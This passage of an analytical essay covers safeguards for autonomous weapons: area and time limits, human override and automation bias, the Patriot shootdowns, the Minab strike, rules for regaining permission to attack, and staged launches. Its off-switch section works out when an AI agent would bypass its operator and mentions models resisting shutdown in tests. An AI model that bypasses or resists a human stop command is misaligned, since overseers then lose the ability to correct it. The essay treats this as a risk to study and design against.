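The monitor also needs a rule for whether to allow attacks when the munition's position is too uncertain. Forbidding them lets the enemy stop the munition from attacking by jamming it, while permitting them removes the area limit when the munition is most likely to be off course. For a weapon near civilians, forbidding attacks is clearly the better choice, and the army has to accept that jamming will sometimes protect enemy tanks. Limits on time and on the number of attacks hold under either rule, which is a good reason not to rely on an area limit alone.

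### Whether tight limits make the weapons useless

The main objection to bounded action is that it removes the reason for having autonomous weapons. An army sends a munition to search because it does not know where the enemy is. If it shrinks the search area from 100 square kilometres to four without better intelligence, the number of tanks inside falls from 20 to an average of 0.8, and the munition will often find nothing. A cap on launches could leave a defender unable to stop a large attack. An enemy that learns these munitions avoid places with civilians can also park its tanks in villages, which would put more civilians in danger.

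The ICRC can reply that armies already accept most of these limits. *Autonomous weapons*, an earlier statement of the ICRC's proposals, described them as in line with current military practice. American policy already requires autonomous weapons to finish their attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. But this reply has become weaker, because the ICRC itself now warns that militaries are loosening the constraints on where they use autonomous weapons and against what. Ukraine's reported use of Hornets also suggests that at least one army thinks long-range munitions with AI targeting are worth using in large numbers, even if people approve many of the attacks.

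Scharre's better reply is that the value of autonomy varies with the task. Autonomy is clearly valuable for defence against missiles, because a large salvo can overwhelm human operators. More than 30 countries have defensive systems with autonomous modes for this purpose. These systems protect a small area and fire at targets that few civilian objects resemble, so tight limits on target and area barely reduce their usefulness, though they need plenty of ammunition. Scharre found the case for fully autonomous attack less clear, since people in nearby aircraft could often approve targets over short-range radio links that resist jamming. He was writing in 2016, and jamming in Ukraine has since made it harder to count on reliable links.

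The objection about villages is the hardest to answer, because the limit gives the enemy a place to hide. But an army that refuses to send an unsupervised munition into a village can still attack the tanks there in other ways. The ICRC argues that, even without the limit, the law may require the army to use a different weapon if a feasible one would let a person intervene before the strike and so reduce harm to civilians. The army might also be able to use the same munition if an operator has to approve its attack.

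## Human override

A human override can in principle deal with things that limits on area or time can't account for, such as a surrendering crew or a bus that has just arrived. But it works only if a person sees the mistake, understands it in time and has a working link to the weapon.

### The time an override takes

Suppose the munition mistakes a tractor for a tank and starts to dive. The operator has to notice the attack, understand that the target is a tractor, decide to abort and send the command. The munition then has to turn away. All of this must happen before the dive ends, and a dive from 500 metres lasts 18 seconds.

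A missile defence sets a similar problem. Suppose a ship's radar detects a fast object 30 km away, approaching at 600 metres per second, and the system labels it a missile. If the ship has to fire before the object is within 18 km, the crew has 20 seconds to find out whether it is really a friendly jet. With invented but plausible times for each step, the two cases compare like this:

| Step | Missile defence | Munition in its dive |
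|---|---|---|
| Notice | 2 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Understand | 8 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Decide | 4 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Transmit | Almost none | 1 second |
| Take effect | 1 second | 3 seconds |
| **Time needed** | **15 seconds** | **19 seconds** |
| **Time available** | **20 seconds** | **18 seconds** |

The ship's crew has five seconds to spare on average. If the time they take typically varies by about five seconds either way, they will be too late roughly one time in six. If four objects arrive together, one person would need a minute to check them all.

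The munition's operator is a second too late, but this is much easier to fix because the munition doesn't have to dive at once. If it reports its target and then circles for a minute, the operator has 78 seconds. A real tank could drive about 670 metres in that minute, but the munition could follow it. The ship can't wait, because a real missile would hit it. Human override therefore suits the munition better than the missile defence, as long as the radio link works.

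### How much error an override removes

The link and the operator both have to work, so the benefit depends on their product:

Remaining error = p(1 − ac)

Here p is the probability that an attack would be a false engagement without an override, a is the probability that the link works in time, and c is the share of errors the operator catches when it does. Suppose p is 0.02 and c is 0.6. Jamming brought down the drone in 31 per cent of Jajcay's sorties in Ukraine, so 0.7 is a reasonable value for a. The remaining error is 0.02 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.6), or about 0.012. In 1,000 attacks, the operator would reduce false engagements from 20 to about 12.

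A perfect link would reduce the rate to eight in 1,000, and a perfect operator with the same poor link would reduce it to six. To reach one in 1,000, the link and the operator would each have to succeed about 97.5 per cent of the time.

Better software may also make the operator worse at catching errors. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people missed more of a machine's errors when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose new software halves p to 0.01, but the operator becomes less attentive and c falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The remaining error is then about 0.008, which is still an improvement, but a smaller one than if c had stayed at 0.6.

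Operators also stop attacks that they should have allowed. If the munition's operator wrongly stops 10 per cent of the correct attacks they are able to stop, they will lose about 69 correct attacks per 1,000 to prevent eight wrong ones. That may be acceptable near a village, but not when the tanks are about to overrun friendly troops. In some tasks, intervening is a mistake. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots on American aircraft carriers, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

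### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In semi-automatic mode, the American air-defence system Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement; in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, recalls that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, warned the Army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode.

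On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The system's criteria for this class were broad enough to cover many such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent.

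Several other safeguards had failed. The Tornado's identification transponder did not respond to the battery's query, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments may not have shown. All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about what else was flying.

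The crew had about one minute to decide, longer than in either case in the table above. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that an American investigation found no negligence, because the crew had followed their procedures and rules.

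Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready, which was meant to give people a chance to check again before firing. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. While searching for the supposed missile, the interceptor hit an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

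An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the board was judging the officer in hindsight. The safeguard was also badly designed. One order both prepared the launchers and removed the last barrier to firing, so the officer permitted an attack without deciding to make one.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had also engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and had probably destroyed every one. Two of its 11 engagements (18 per cent) were therefore against friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so there was one such loss for every 20,500 sorties. There were thousands of friendly sorties for each real missile, and this base-rate problem made an instruction to trust the system particularly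 dangerous.

The board recommended more operator control, although it accepted that heavy missile attacks would need a largely automatic system. Hawley agrees about heavy attacks but doubts that people can supervise such a system well. After the shootdowns, an Army general described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Someone who has watched a machine work correctly for hours is slow to notice a fault, and may have lost the skill to take over. Hawley wanted longer training built around difficult cases instead of drills. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses, but in 2017 Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

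### Experiments on automation bias

"Automation bias" is psychologists' term for the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, which leads an operator to let through attacks that should be stopped. The opposite error is "algorithm aversion", or rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust. An operator who makes this error stops attacks that should go ahead.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest military experiment on human override. The researchers asked 9,016 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds, each participant had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, participants then received advice from either an AI or a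 human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and how often they had used it. Using a model fitted to the data, Horowitz and Kahn estimate the rate at 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

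Changing an answer isn't always an error, though. Participants got only about 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, when guessing would give 50 per cent, so many had good reason to listen to an adviser. The 25 per cent figure therefore measures how much the advice influenced people, rather than how often automation bias led them to a wrong answer.

Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring errors when they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could work out the right answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. Adjusted to count only trials in which the AI was wrong, the figures were about 8 per cent and 18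 per cent.

This gives some support to the idea that training can reduce automation bias, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the public's 52 per cent, and they took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but other differences may remain. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that interface design can contribute to automation bias even in highly trained pilots.

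Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make algorithm aversion the more common problem. But this figure seems to include many trials in which the cadet was already right and had no reason to switch. They analysed 516 trials with cadets, which is about the total number of easy rounds with AI advice. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the cadet's first answer in only about half of those rounds.

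Real operators may do worse than the cadets for two reasons. The cadets gave their own answer before seeing the machine's advice, while an operator often sees the machine's label first. The experiment also could not test whether people notice a problem when the machine raises no alert, which the supervisor of an automatic weapon has to do. Armies could address the first problem by hiding the munition's label until the operator has recorded what they see. This would take a few more seconds, and there is usually time for that.

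### Approval or veto

Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, distinguishes five levels of human control:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software offers a list of targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
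5. Software selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Patriot's semi-automatic mode is at level 3 and its automatic mode is at level 4. Sharkey considers level 1 ideal and would accept level 2 if people deliberate about each target on the list. He rejects both level 3 and level 4 because of automation bias, and level 4 also because it leaves too little time for doubt.

Approval and veto differ most when the link fails. Using the same figures, suppose the munition nominates 1,000 targets, of which 20 are wrong, and the operator never stops a correct attack. Under a veto, the munition makes about 12 wrong attacks and 980 right ones. Approval blocks the attack when the link fails, so the munition makes about six wrong attacks and 686 right ones.

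Requiring approval therefore halves the number of false engagements, but mostly because the munition attacks less often. The share of its attacks that are wrong falls only from 1.2 to 0.8 per cent. With a perfect link, the two rules would give the same results, unless people pay more attention when they must approve an attack than when they only have to watch for one.

Approval can become a habit. An operator who has approved 49 correct nominations in a row may approve the fiftieth without looking at it. Hawley found that armies came to treat the requirement for "positive human control" as satisfied if someone was sitting at the console. Habitual approval is harder at Sharkey's level 2, where the operator has to compare several targets and choose from a list, but the operator may still assume that everything on the list is a lawful target.

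For a munition near civilians, approval seems clearly better than a veto, because if the link is lost or the operator is distracted, the only result is that a tank escapes. Approval is much harder to defend for a ship under heavy missile attack, because one operator could not check every missile in time. The crew's most useful decision there is when to switch on the automatic mode, and a clear display of the current mode might have saved the F/A-18 pilot.

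### Maven and the Minab school strike

Approval can also become difficult when there are too many targets. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines images and other intelligence to help American military staff identify targets. People decide what to attack, so it is not an autonomous weapon. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, a unit of 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff.

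American forces used Maven extensively in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The children's deaths and Maven's wide use are well established, but the cause of the mistake is not.

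Press accounts citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

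The number of strikes alone cannot show that people approved them carelessly. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, far too fast for a single reviewer, but 50 reviewers on duty at all times could each have spent more than an hour per target. Staff may also have approved many of the targets before the war began. In an earlier case, press reports claimed that Israeli operators had only seconds to review targets from an AI system called Lavender, but Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect and that the outcomes reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

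If outdated intelligence was the cause, more time might not have saved the school. An officer could study a file for an hour and still approve the strike if every document in it described the building as a military site. The officer can catch this kind of error only with a separate source, such as a recent image, and a reason to check it.

The Pentagon's records could settle much of this, especially if they show the date of the newest image the approving officer saw, how long the officer had the file open, what Maven contributed to it, and whether the reported warnings reached the officer. If the officer had a week-old picture of children in a playground and approved the strike in ten seconds, human review failed. If Maven displayed an old label as current, much of the fault lies with the software or its data.

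### A five-second minimum

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, proposed that Congress require a window of at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

ARI bases its five-second minimum partly on a laboratory study of how quickly drivers understand a traffic scene. According to ARI, people need about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven. ARI says operators also need training, well-designed displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

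The proposal has advantages. It would make human involvement the default, so commanders would have to justify removing it. Investigators could check compliance from a weapon's logs, which they cannot do with a phrase like "appropriate levels of human judgment". The delay would also matter little for a weapon like the munition, because a tank at 40 km/h moves only 56 metres in five seconds.

But five seconds is probably too short to do much good. Deciding whether a blurred shape is a tank or a tractor, and whether its crew is surrendering, is a different task from understanding a traffic scene. ARI argues that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot properly assess and override a machine's recommendation, which is hard to reconcile with a minimum of five. ARI says the Patriot crew had under ten seconds in the Tornado case, but the British inquiry put the time at about a minute. That is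 about 12 times the proposed minimum, and the crew still fired.

The rule also doesn't limit how many decisions one person may make. At five seconds each, a single officer could approve 1,000 targets in 83 minutes without breaking it. A better rule would limit each operator's decisions per hour and set the minimum time per decision by experiment. Testers could show operators a mixture of correct and incorrect nominations, vary the time allowed, and find the point after which more time no longer helps them catch a larger share of the errors. That time would probably differ between a tank in open desert and a van in a town.

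### The off-switch game

An override also depends on the machine obeying the command to stop. A simple munition's software only labels images and steers, so it has no goal that disobeying would serve. An AI agent that plans its own actions might resist the command. If its only goal is to destroy an armoured column, preventing anyone from switching it off first would help it reach that goal.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models when a machine would let a human switch it off. The machine moves first. It can act immediately and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the machine off. The machine tries to maximise U, the action's value to the human, but it does not know U.

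If the human always makes the right choice, waiting can never be worse than the other options. Its advantage over the better of them is the smaller of two quantities:

Advantage of waiting = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }

The advantage of letting the human decide depends on the expected value of the good actions the human would allow and the expected harm of the bad actions the human would prevent. It is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to its action being good and some to its being bad.

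For example, suppose an agent calculates a 90 per cent chance that a vehicle is a tank and a 10 per cent chance that it is a bus. Destroying a tank earns 10 points and destroying a bus loses 40. Attacking immediately scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40, or 5 points on average, and switching itself off scores 0. Waiting for a perfect operator, who allows every attack on a tank and stops every attack on a bus, scores 0.9 × 10, or 9 points on average. The agent therefore expects 4 more points from leaving the off switch enabled than from attacking immediately.

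The result changes if the operator makes mistakes. Suppose the operator stops only 60 per cent of attacks on buses and wrongly stops 30 per cent of attacks on tanks. Waiting for the operator is then worth 0.9 × 10 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 40 × 0.4, or 4.7 points. The agent would do better by bypassing the operator, which is worth 5 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

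A very confident agent may also bypass an imperfect operator. If it puts the chance of a tank at 99 per cent, attacking immediately is worth 9.5 points and waiting for a perfect operator is worth 9.9. If the operator catches every bus but wrongly blocks one tank in 20, waiting is worth only about 9.4, so the agent would attack without waiting. This would be reasonable if the agent really were right 99 per cent of the time. But recognition software can be confidently wrong in an unfamiliar place, and an agent that relied on it would then bypass the operator when it most needed correcting.

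Later work supports the same conclusion. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any set of beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) notes that a machine has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what people want and expects them to choose badly.

The game describes an idealised machine that shares the human's goals, but developers do not know how to guarantee that a real agent does. In tests, some AI models have resisted being stopped. For a weapon, it would be unwise to rely on the agent's incentives when an engineer can let the stop command control the warhead independently of the agent, as with a runtime monitor. This is straightforward for one munition with its own receiver. It is harder for an agent that directs hundreds of weapons, because the operators may depend on the same network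 as the agent, and even on the agent's reports, to know when to stop it.

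## Recall, safe states and the return of permission to attack

A command to stop is useful only if the weapon has something safe to do next. A loitering munition that breaks off its dive could circle, fly home or blow itself up over an empty field, and engineers have to choose which before launch. The army also has to find out what went wrong before the same error occurs in other munitions. Recoverability covers both tasks, but once a munition has killed people on a bus, the army can only stop the error from recurring or spreading.

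### Four levels of recovery

What people can still save depends on how far the error has gone:

| What has gone wrong | What people can still prevent | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| A munition is diving at a tractor | The strike itself | A few seconds, and a way to abort |
| A munition has lost its position or its radio link | An attack in the wrong place, or a live warhead left on the ground | A safe state that the munition can reach by itself |
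| Every munition with the same software has the same fault | Strikes by munitions still on the ground | Someone who checks what the earlier ones hit |
| A wrong strike has started a crisis between states | Further fighting | Time, and a way to convince the other government that it was a mistake |

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. An army that cannot stop one of its 100 munitions from diving may still be able to ground the other 99. Even if it does so within minutes, it could still face a war if the first one hit a neutral country's warship.

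### Abort, return and self-destruction

Aborting means breaking off an attack before the warhead explodes. Given the times in the earlier override example, an abort works only until about four seconds before impact, when the munition is about 110 metres from its target. After that, the best option is to disarm the warhead. The munition would still hit the bus at 100 km/h and might kill someone, but it would be much less likely to kill 50 people.

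A munition that has aborted can return if it has enough fuel and can determine its position. From 40 km away, the flight home takes 24 minutes and ends with a live warhead landing near friendly troops. If the munition cannot return, it can self-destruct, which also prevents the enemy from capturing it, but it needs an empty place to do so. It can also self-deactivate, becoming inert when an essential component, such as a battery, runs down. This does not require a mechanism to work at the right moment, but it leaves explosives on the ground.

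Different weapons need different safe states. A slow ground robot can safely switch off its motors, but an aircraft would crash, so its safe state must keep it flying. A mine is safe when it can no longer explode. A ship's missile defence has no state that is safe for everyone, because holding fire protects airliners but exposes the ship to missiles. Its least bad fallback is probably to require a person's approval for each shot, although one operator could not keep up with a heavy attack. Designers therefore have to decide which failure would be worse, and the answer may change when a war begins.

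### The record of self-destructing mines

*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996*, an agreement on landmines, also sets numerical limits on how often a weapon may fail to reach a safe state. No more than 10 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each of these mines must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still functions as a mine after 120 days.

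If 10 per cent of the mines fail to self-destruct, the backup can fail in at most 1 per cent of those if no more than 1 mine in 1,000 is to stay active (0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001). Neither mechanism has to be extraordinarily reliable, as long as they do not tend to fail together. A battery is a good backup because it runs down even if the timer is broken.

The agreement has been in force since December 1998 and the United Nations lists 107 parties, but it has large exceptions. Mines that troops lay by hand are exempt from the limits if they are inside a fenced and guarded area. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible", with no maximum failure rate. States could also postpone compliance for older mines by up to nine years.

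American forces reported using about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, before these limits existed. According to GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a study by Congress's audit agency, the Pentagon put the failure rate at one in 10,000, or about 12 failures. But a contractor that cleared one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield reported finding 1,977 mines.

That is about 1.7 per cent of all the mines used, even if none remained anywhere else. It is within the later 10 per cent limit, but more than 160 times the Pentagon's figure. If each of the other six sectors had contained as many, the rate would have been nearly 12 per cent, but GAO could not get counts for them.

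It is also unclear how many of the 1,977 mines would have broken the 120-day limit. The contractor's staff treated them all as dangerous. Some staff said they had seen what they thought were mines of this kind explode for no apparent reason more than a year after the war. A mine that no longer reacts to a footstep has stopped functioning as a mine, so it might meet the limit even though it could still explode and kill someone.

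The Department of Defense replied that GAO's draft relied on unsupported assertions and confused mines with other unexploded munitions. It offered no alternative count, and its own manager for mines had visited the clearance operation and judged the records thorough. But the contractor's data have a serious problem, because they include 746 mines of one artillery-fired type and the department says its forces fired only 432. Either the contractor misidentified some of them or American forces fired more than they recorded.

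Even without the contractor's count, a failure rate of one in 10,000 looks too optimistic. The Army's 1998 field manual gave a rate of 2 to 5 per cent, and in an Army study in 2000 more than 7 per cent of that artillery-fired type were duds. The main evidence for such a low rate comes from a proving ground, where testers set out almost 67,000 mines over 14 years and found none still live afterwards. By the formula for trials without a failure, this supports a rate below about one in 22,000, but only for conditions like those at the proving ground. According to Army manuals, these mines are less reliable on sand, snow, slopes and hard surfaces.

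Even a device as simple as a timer and a battery can do much worse in a desert than in a test, so an army should be cautious about test results for a munition that has to navigate home.

### Oktenli's rule for regaining permission

When a munition has a temporary problem, its software can give up permission to attack and keep the munition flying until conditions improve, so it doesn't have to return. Engineers use the term "permission state" for the set of actions that the software may carry out at a given moment without new human input. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, argued in an August 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute that designers have paid too little attention to how a weapon regains permission to attack.

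Suppose jamming cuts the munition's radio link and makes its position uncertain, and the software correctly withdraws permission to attack. If the rule for recovery is just the reverse of the rule for failure, a single clean position update restores permission at once, although the next update may be false again. An enemy who works this out can influence when the munition attacks by switching the jammer on and off.

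Oktenli proposes the rule "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." Permission would shrink as soon as any required evidence failed. It would return only when the evidence had stayed good for some time, a second source agreed, an operator gave new approval, or some combination of these. The recovered permission would be valid only for the evidence it was based on, so if the target track or the software version changed before the strike, the munition would have to qualify again. Developers would list in advance what must be true for each action, from navigating to attacking, and lawyers would review the list. Testers would then try to defeat the recovery rule, for example with pulses of jamming.

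American policy already requires a weapon that cannot complete an attack within its limits to end the attack or get further input from an operator. The policy does not specify what evidence the weapon needs before it may try again.

*Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026) describes a related design for AI agents, in which software uses current evidence to decide, at the moment of each action, whether the agent may take it. This prevents an attack based on outdated permission. But unless the evidence must also persist for some time, permission would return whenever the jamming paused.

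In an earlier article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli argued that the permission check should sit outside the AI model, because an enemy who can manipulate the model's inputs may also manipulate its decisions not to attack. The recovery rule could therefore run on the munition's runtime monitor.

### Two thresholds and a waiting time

Oktenli applies the idea with numerical thresholds in a design for a small wheeled robot, the *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed*. Its software computes a trust score between 0 and 1 from how well the robot's sensors agree. The robot loses permissions when the score falls below 0.6 and regains them only when it rises above 0.8. It must also spend a minimum time at each level before moving up.

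The table applies these thresholds to an invented series of scores, one per second, for a munition under intermittent jamming. In the last column, the score must stay above 0.8 for three seconds in a row.

| Second | Score | One threshold at 0.6 | Thresholds at 0.6 and 0.8 | Two thresholds and a wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | May attack | May attack | May attack |
| 2 | 0.55 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
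| 3 | 0.65 | May attack | Blocked | Blocked |
| 4 | 0.58 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| 5 | 0.83 | May attack | May attack | Blocked |
| 6 | 0.57 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| 7 | 0.84 | May attack | May attack | Blocked |
| 8 | 0.85 | May attack | May attack | Blocked |
| 9 | 0.86 | May attack | May attack | May attack |

With one threshold, permission changes six times in nine seconds. Adding the second threshold prevents the changes caused by scores that hover around 0.6, but a brief good reading at second 5 still restores permission. Adding the wait prevents that restoration too.

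The robot's design also allows no more than two changes in any ten seconds. For a weapon, that cap should apply only to increases in permission. If it applied to every change, a weapon whose permission had been reduced and then restored could not have it reduced again within the same ten seconds, and would remain free to attack.

These designs have had little testing. According to the project's description, the robot has yet to be assembled and physically tested. Oktenli's recovery software, *Cognitive Authority Recovery Architecture (CARA)* (2026), weighs five kinds of evidence, including the trend in sensor trust, confirmation by an operator and the time since permission was lost. It has been through more than 27,000 simulated trials, but Oktenli says it still lacks tests on real hardware and a proof that nothing can bypass it.

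Independent simulations suggest that the details of such a rule matter a great deal. In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) compared a rule that cuts an AI agent's authority at once and restores it slowly with a symmetric rule that needed three readings in a row to change authority in either direction. In each of 100 simulated runs, the agent's condition was poor for 20 time steps. After a sudden decline, the fast-cutting rule left the agent with too much authority for an average of 0.8 steps, compared with 9.8 for the symmetric rule. When the same decline was spread over 5 to 20 steps, the fast-cutting rule did worse, leaving the agent with too much authority for 15.9 to 18.9 steps, compared with about 10 for the symmetric rule.

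This rule reacted only to a sharp drop between two readings, so a slow decline almost never triggered it. An enemy could exploit the same weakness by shifting a munition's satellite-derived position a few metres at a time. A fixed lower threshold, like Oktenli's 0.6, avoids the problem if the score falls. But if the false signal changes slowly enough, the sensors may still agree closely enough to keep the score high.

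Such rules also make a weapon less predictable. When the score is between 0.6 and 0.8, whether a munition may attack depends on what happened to it earlier, so two identical munitions over the same road could have different permissions. Shihab and colleagues describe two agents in identical conditions that ended three levels apart on a six-level scale. A commander would need to see each munition's permission state, since the conditions alone would not reveal it.

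### Jamming to create a sanctuary

One objection is that if degraded signals take away a weapon's permission to attack, the enemy will jam continuously and be safe. Oktenli replies that the enemy is already jamming, and that leaving the permission in place would not defeat the jammer. The weapon would attack on worse evidence.

Oktenli also proposes a "degraded-mode floor", a set of useful actions that the weapon keeps when it loses others. A jammed munition might still navigate, follow a target, relay data or return. For instance, a munition that finds its position by matching roads and rivers to stored images would still know where it is when satellite signals fail. A jammed munition might even keep permission to attack some types of target if several independent sensors on board agree.

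This works well against continuous jamming, but slow recovery makes brief jamming more effective. Suppose the munition needs 30 seconds of clean signals before it may attack. An enemy can keep permission from returning by jamming for one second in every 30, which adds up to only one minute over a thirty-minute search. Oktenli observes that intermittent jamming can take fewer resources and be harder to locate than continuous jamming, which makes the problem worse. A rule that restored permission after one good reading would force the enemy to jam almost all the time, but it would also let the enemy choose when the munition may attack.

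This is acceptable for a munition near a village, but not for a missile defence. The ship in the earlier example had 20 seconds to fire, so a 30-second wait would leave it defenceless. Oktenli accepts that the recovery rule should differ between weapons, and contrasts a short-range defence under heavy attack with a loitering munition near civilians, but gives no waiting time for either.

Armies could experiment to decide how long to withhold permission to attack, counting how many wrong attacks each extra second prevents and how many correct ones it blocks. *GATE-DT* (2026) reports a similar measurement for a retail system, where the safeguard prevented about 2.2 unsafe actions for each additional legitimate action it held up. Full permission took one to two minutes to return after the disruption ended. A shop can usually process a delayed order later, but the same delay can matter more in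 combat, where a tank at 40 km/h travels 1.3 km in two minutes.

### Releasing munitions in stages

A recovery rule on each munition does little to contain a shared-cause failure, because every munition may have the same fault and report no problem. Someone observing from outside has to notice the pattern of failures and stop the launches.

Suppose an army has 100 munitions, and a fault in their software will make every one of them strike the wrong target. If the army launches them all together, it makes 100 wrong strikes. If it launches them in batches of ten and has a 90 per cent chance of detecting the fault after each batch, the second batch flies only one time in ten, the third one time in 100, and so on:

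Expected wrong strikes = 10 × (1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + …) ≈ 11

Most of the remaining harm comes from the first batch, which no later check can prevent. The result also depends heavily on the 90 per cent chance of detection. The expected number is 20 if that chance is 50 per cent, and 65 if it is 10 per cent.

A 90 per cent chance is less demanding than it sounds, because recognising one wrong strike in a batch is enough to stop the next. If the people who check can recognise each wrong strike only one time in five, and their chances are independent, they will catch at least one in ten with a probability of 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 per cent. On that assumption, smaller batches are safer even though each provides less evidence:

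| Munitions per batch | Chance of detecting the fault after a batch | Expected wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 20 |
| 10 | 89% | 11 |
| 5 | 67% | 7 |
| 1 | 20% | 5 |

Staging removes a smaller share of the harm when the fault affects only some strikes. If it affects one in five, launching all the strikes at once would cause 20 wrong strikes on average. With batches of ten and the same checkers, the army would have only a one-in-three chance of detecting the fault after each batch, and would make about six wrong strikes. That is a 70 per cent reduction, compared with 89 per cent when the fault affects every strike.

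### What good detection requires

There seems to be no published figure for how often armies notice their own wrong strikes, so the 90 per cent is an assumption. Video from the munition ends at impact and may never arrive if the enemy is jamming, so a second drone that watches the strike would help. Physical traces can also help, as in 1991, when depleted uranium revealed which wrecks American tanks had hit. The leftover mines in Kuwait were found in large numbers only when a contractor cleared the ground.

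The check also has to be independent of the fault. If a map labels a clinic as a barracks, and the analysts use the same map, they will record a successful strike on a barracks. They will have almost no chance of detecting the error, and the army will make all 100 wrong strikes however small its batches are. The same could happen if the video is reviewed by an AI system built on the same model as the munition's. Hiding the munition's label from analysts at first would help them, as it would operators.

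Finally, the army has to wait for the result and act on it. An officer who needs permission from three headquarters to stop a launch may get it after the next batch has flown. Some alarms will also be false. If the checkers wrongly report a fault after 10 per cent of batches, a sound fleet has only a 39 per cent chance of passing all nine checks without a halt. A real fault keeps the fleet grounded for longer, because under Pan and colleagues' approach each software change is a repair that needs new testing.

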